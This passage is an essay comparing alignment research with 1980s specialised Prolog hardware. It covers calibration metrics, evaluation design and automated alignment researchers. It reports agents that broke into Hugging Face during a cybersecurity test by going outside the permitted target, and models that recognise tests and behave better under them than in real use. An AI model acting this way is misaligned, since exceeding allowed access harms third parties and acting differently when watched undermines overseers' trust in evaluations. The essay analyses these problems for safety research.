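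Whether alignment appears to improve with general AI progress can also depend on the formula used to measure it. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent sure. Ren and colleagues compared two common ways of scoring calibration in language models. One score had a correlation of 20.1 per cent with the models' accuracy, while the other, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent. The Brier score averages the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

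Suppose one model is right half the time and always says that it is 50 per cent sure, and another is right 90 per cent of the time and always says 90. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.09, where lower is better:

```
first    0.5 × (1 − 0.5)²  +  0.5 × (0 − 0.5)²   =  0.25
second   0.9 × (1 − 0.9)²  +  0.1 × (0 − 0.9)²   =  0.09
```

A developer who compared the models by Brier score would report that the second is better calibrated, when it only knows more. With the other formula, much of the apparent link between general progress and calibration, the safety property at issue here, disappears.

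A model may also notice that it is being tested, whereas a workstation ran a benchmark the same way whether or not anyone was timing it. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, a Japanese summary of OpenAI's post, describes a chart in which newer and higher-tier models showed more of this awareness on every item. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in practice, so the test was useful for ranking models but not for predicting how often they would misbehave.

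The task also changes as models improve. A Lisp program needed the same additions and list operations in 1993 as in 1985, so any increase in speed was a gain. A more capable model has more ways to get around restrictions, and people give it more access and longer jobs. OpenAI concedes that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

### The cost of being late

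In the 1980s, it often made sense to wait for ordinary computers to get faster. Anyone who needed Prolog to run 1.7 times as fast could wait a little over a year and then buy an ordinary computer. Someone who bought a special machine too early, or kept it too long, lost money and some time, but the loss fell mostly on that buyer, who still had the programs.

A developer who waits for general progress to solve an alignment problem keeps releasing models in the meantime, and some of the resulting harm falls on other people. METR's investigation describes how, in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then used the incident to design a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes outside the permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that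 GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48 per cent of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

That is a large improvement in about two months, but it came after the break-in, and a score of zero on a test modelled on one incident is little evidence about other kinds of incident. Anthropic's checks before release also did not reveal misalignment of such severity in its own models. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

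These harms were limited, and both companies could study them and respond. People who want specialised alignment work done early worry most about a failure that is too large to recover from in this way, or one that a model conceals. If such a failure is possible, a method that arrives two years late may be too late to prevent it. But this supports early work only if the work would be ready in time and would address that failure. MIRI started early, and its leaders lost hope in the engineering programme they began in 2017.

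### Testing methods now and reusing them later

Supporters of the mainstream approach can reply that methods for current models get tested, unlike methods for systems that do not yet exist. Chen and colleagues could discard a bad idea within an hour. OpenAI reruns its fixed tests on each new model, so it notices when something gets worse, as it did with jailbreaks in GPT-6.2. Even the incidents led to tests and, in OpenAI's case, to a measured change in behaviour. The argument is weakest when extended from today's models to much stronger ones. A method that holds up on a model 4.7 times as large has passed a useful check, but the gap between generations of leading models may be larger, and the newer model may also have been trained differently.

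Early specialised work can also survive in another form, as the WAM did on ordinary processors. The automated researchers reused earlier work in much the same way. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on human research from 2023. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimization, mostly direct preference optimization, which also dates from 2023. For jailbreaks, they combined extra safety training with edits to a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses. Researchers had found that direction by studying the internal workings of models.

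When Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy work without the survey of published research, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap instead of 29.4. Each version ran only once, so the difference may be partly chance. If it is real, the published research helped the agents more than the new ideas from the 28 researchers, which had no measurable effect.

Reuse can also limit progress. The WAM held Prolog compilers back until Parma and Aquarius abandoned it, and the automated researchers tended to settle on the dominant approach in the literature. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged sufficiently new. In the open-ended audits, the new method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so unfamiliar ideas can still help, though not reliably.

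Tests may be easier to reuse than training methods. An automated researcher has nothing to optimize until someone has described a failure and found a way to measure it, and Chen and colleagues propose that people do this work. They list unknown and rare failures first among the risks of their approach, and suggest training a model to predict a new system's likely failures from those of earlier versions. OpenAI already turns what its searching agents find into fixed tests, but it has to keep rebuilding them because newer models may recognize a test environment that earlier models treated as real.
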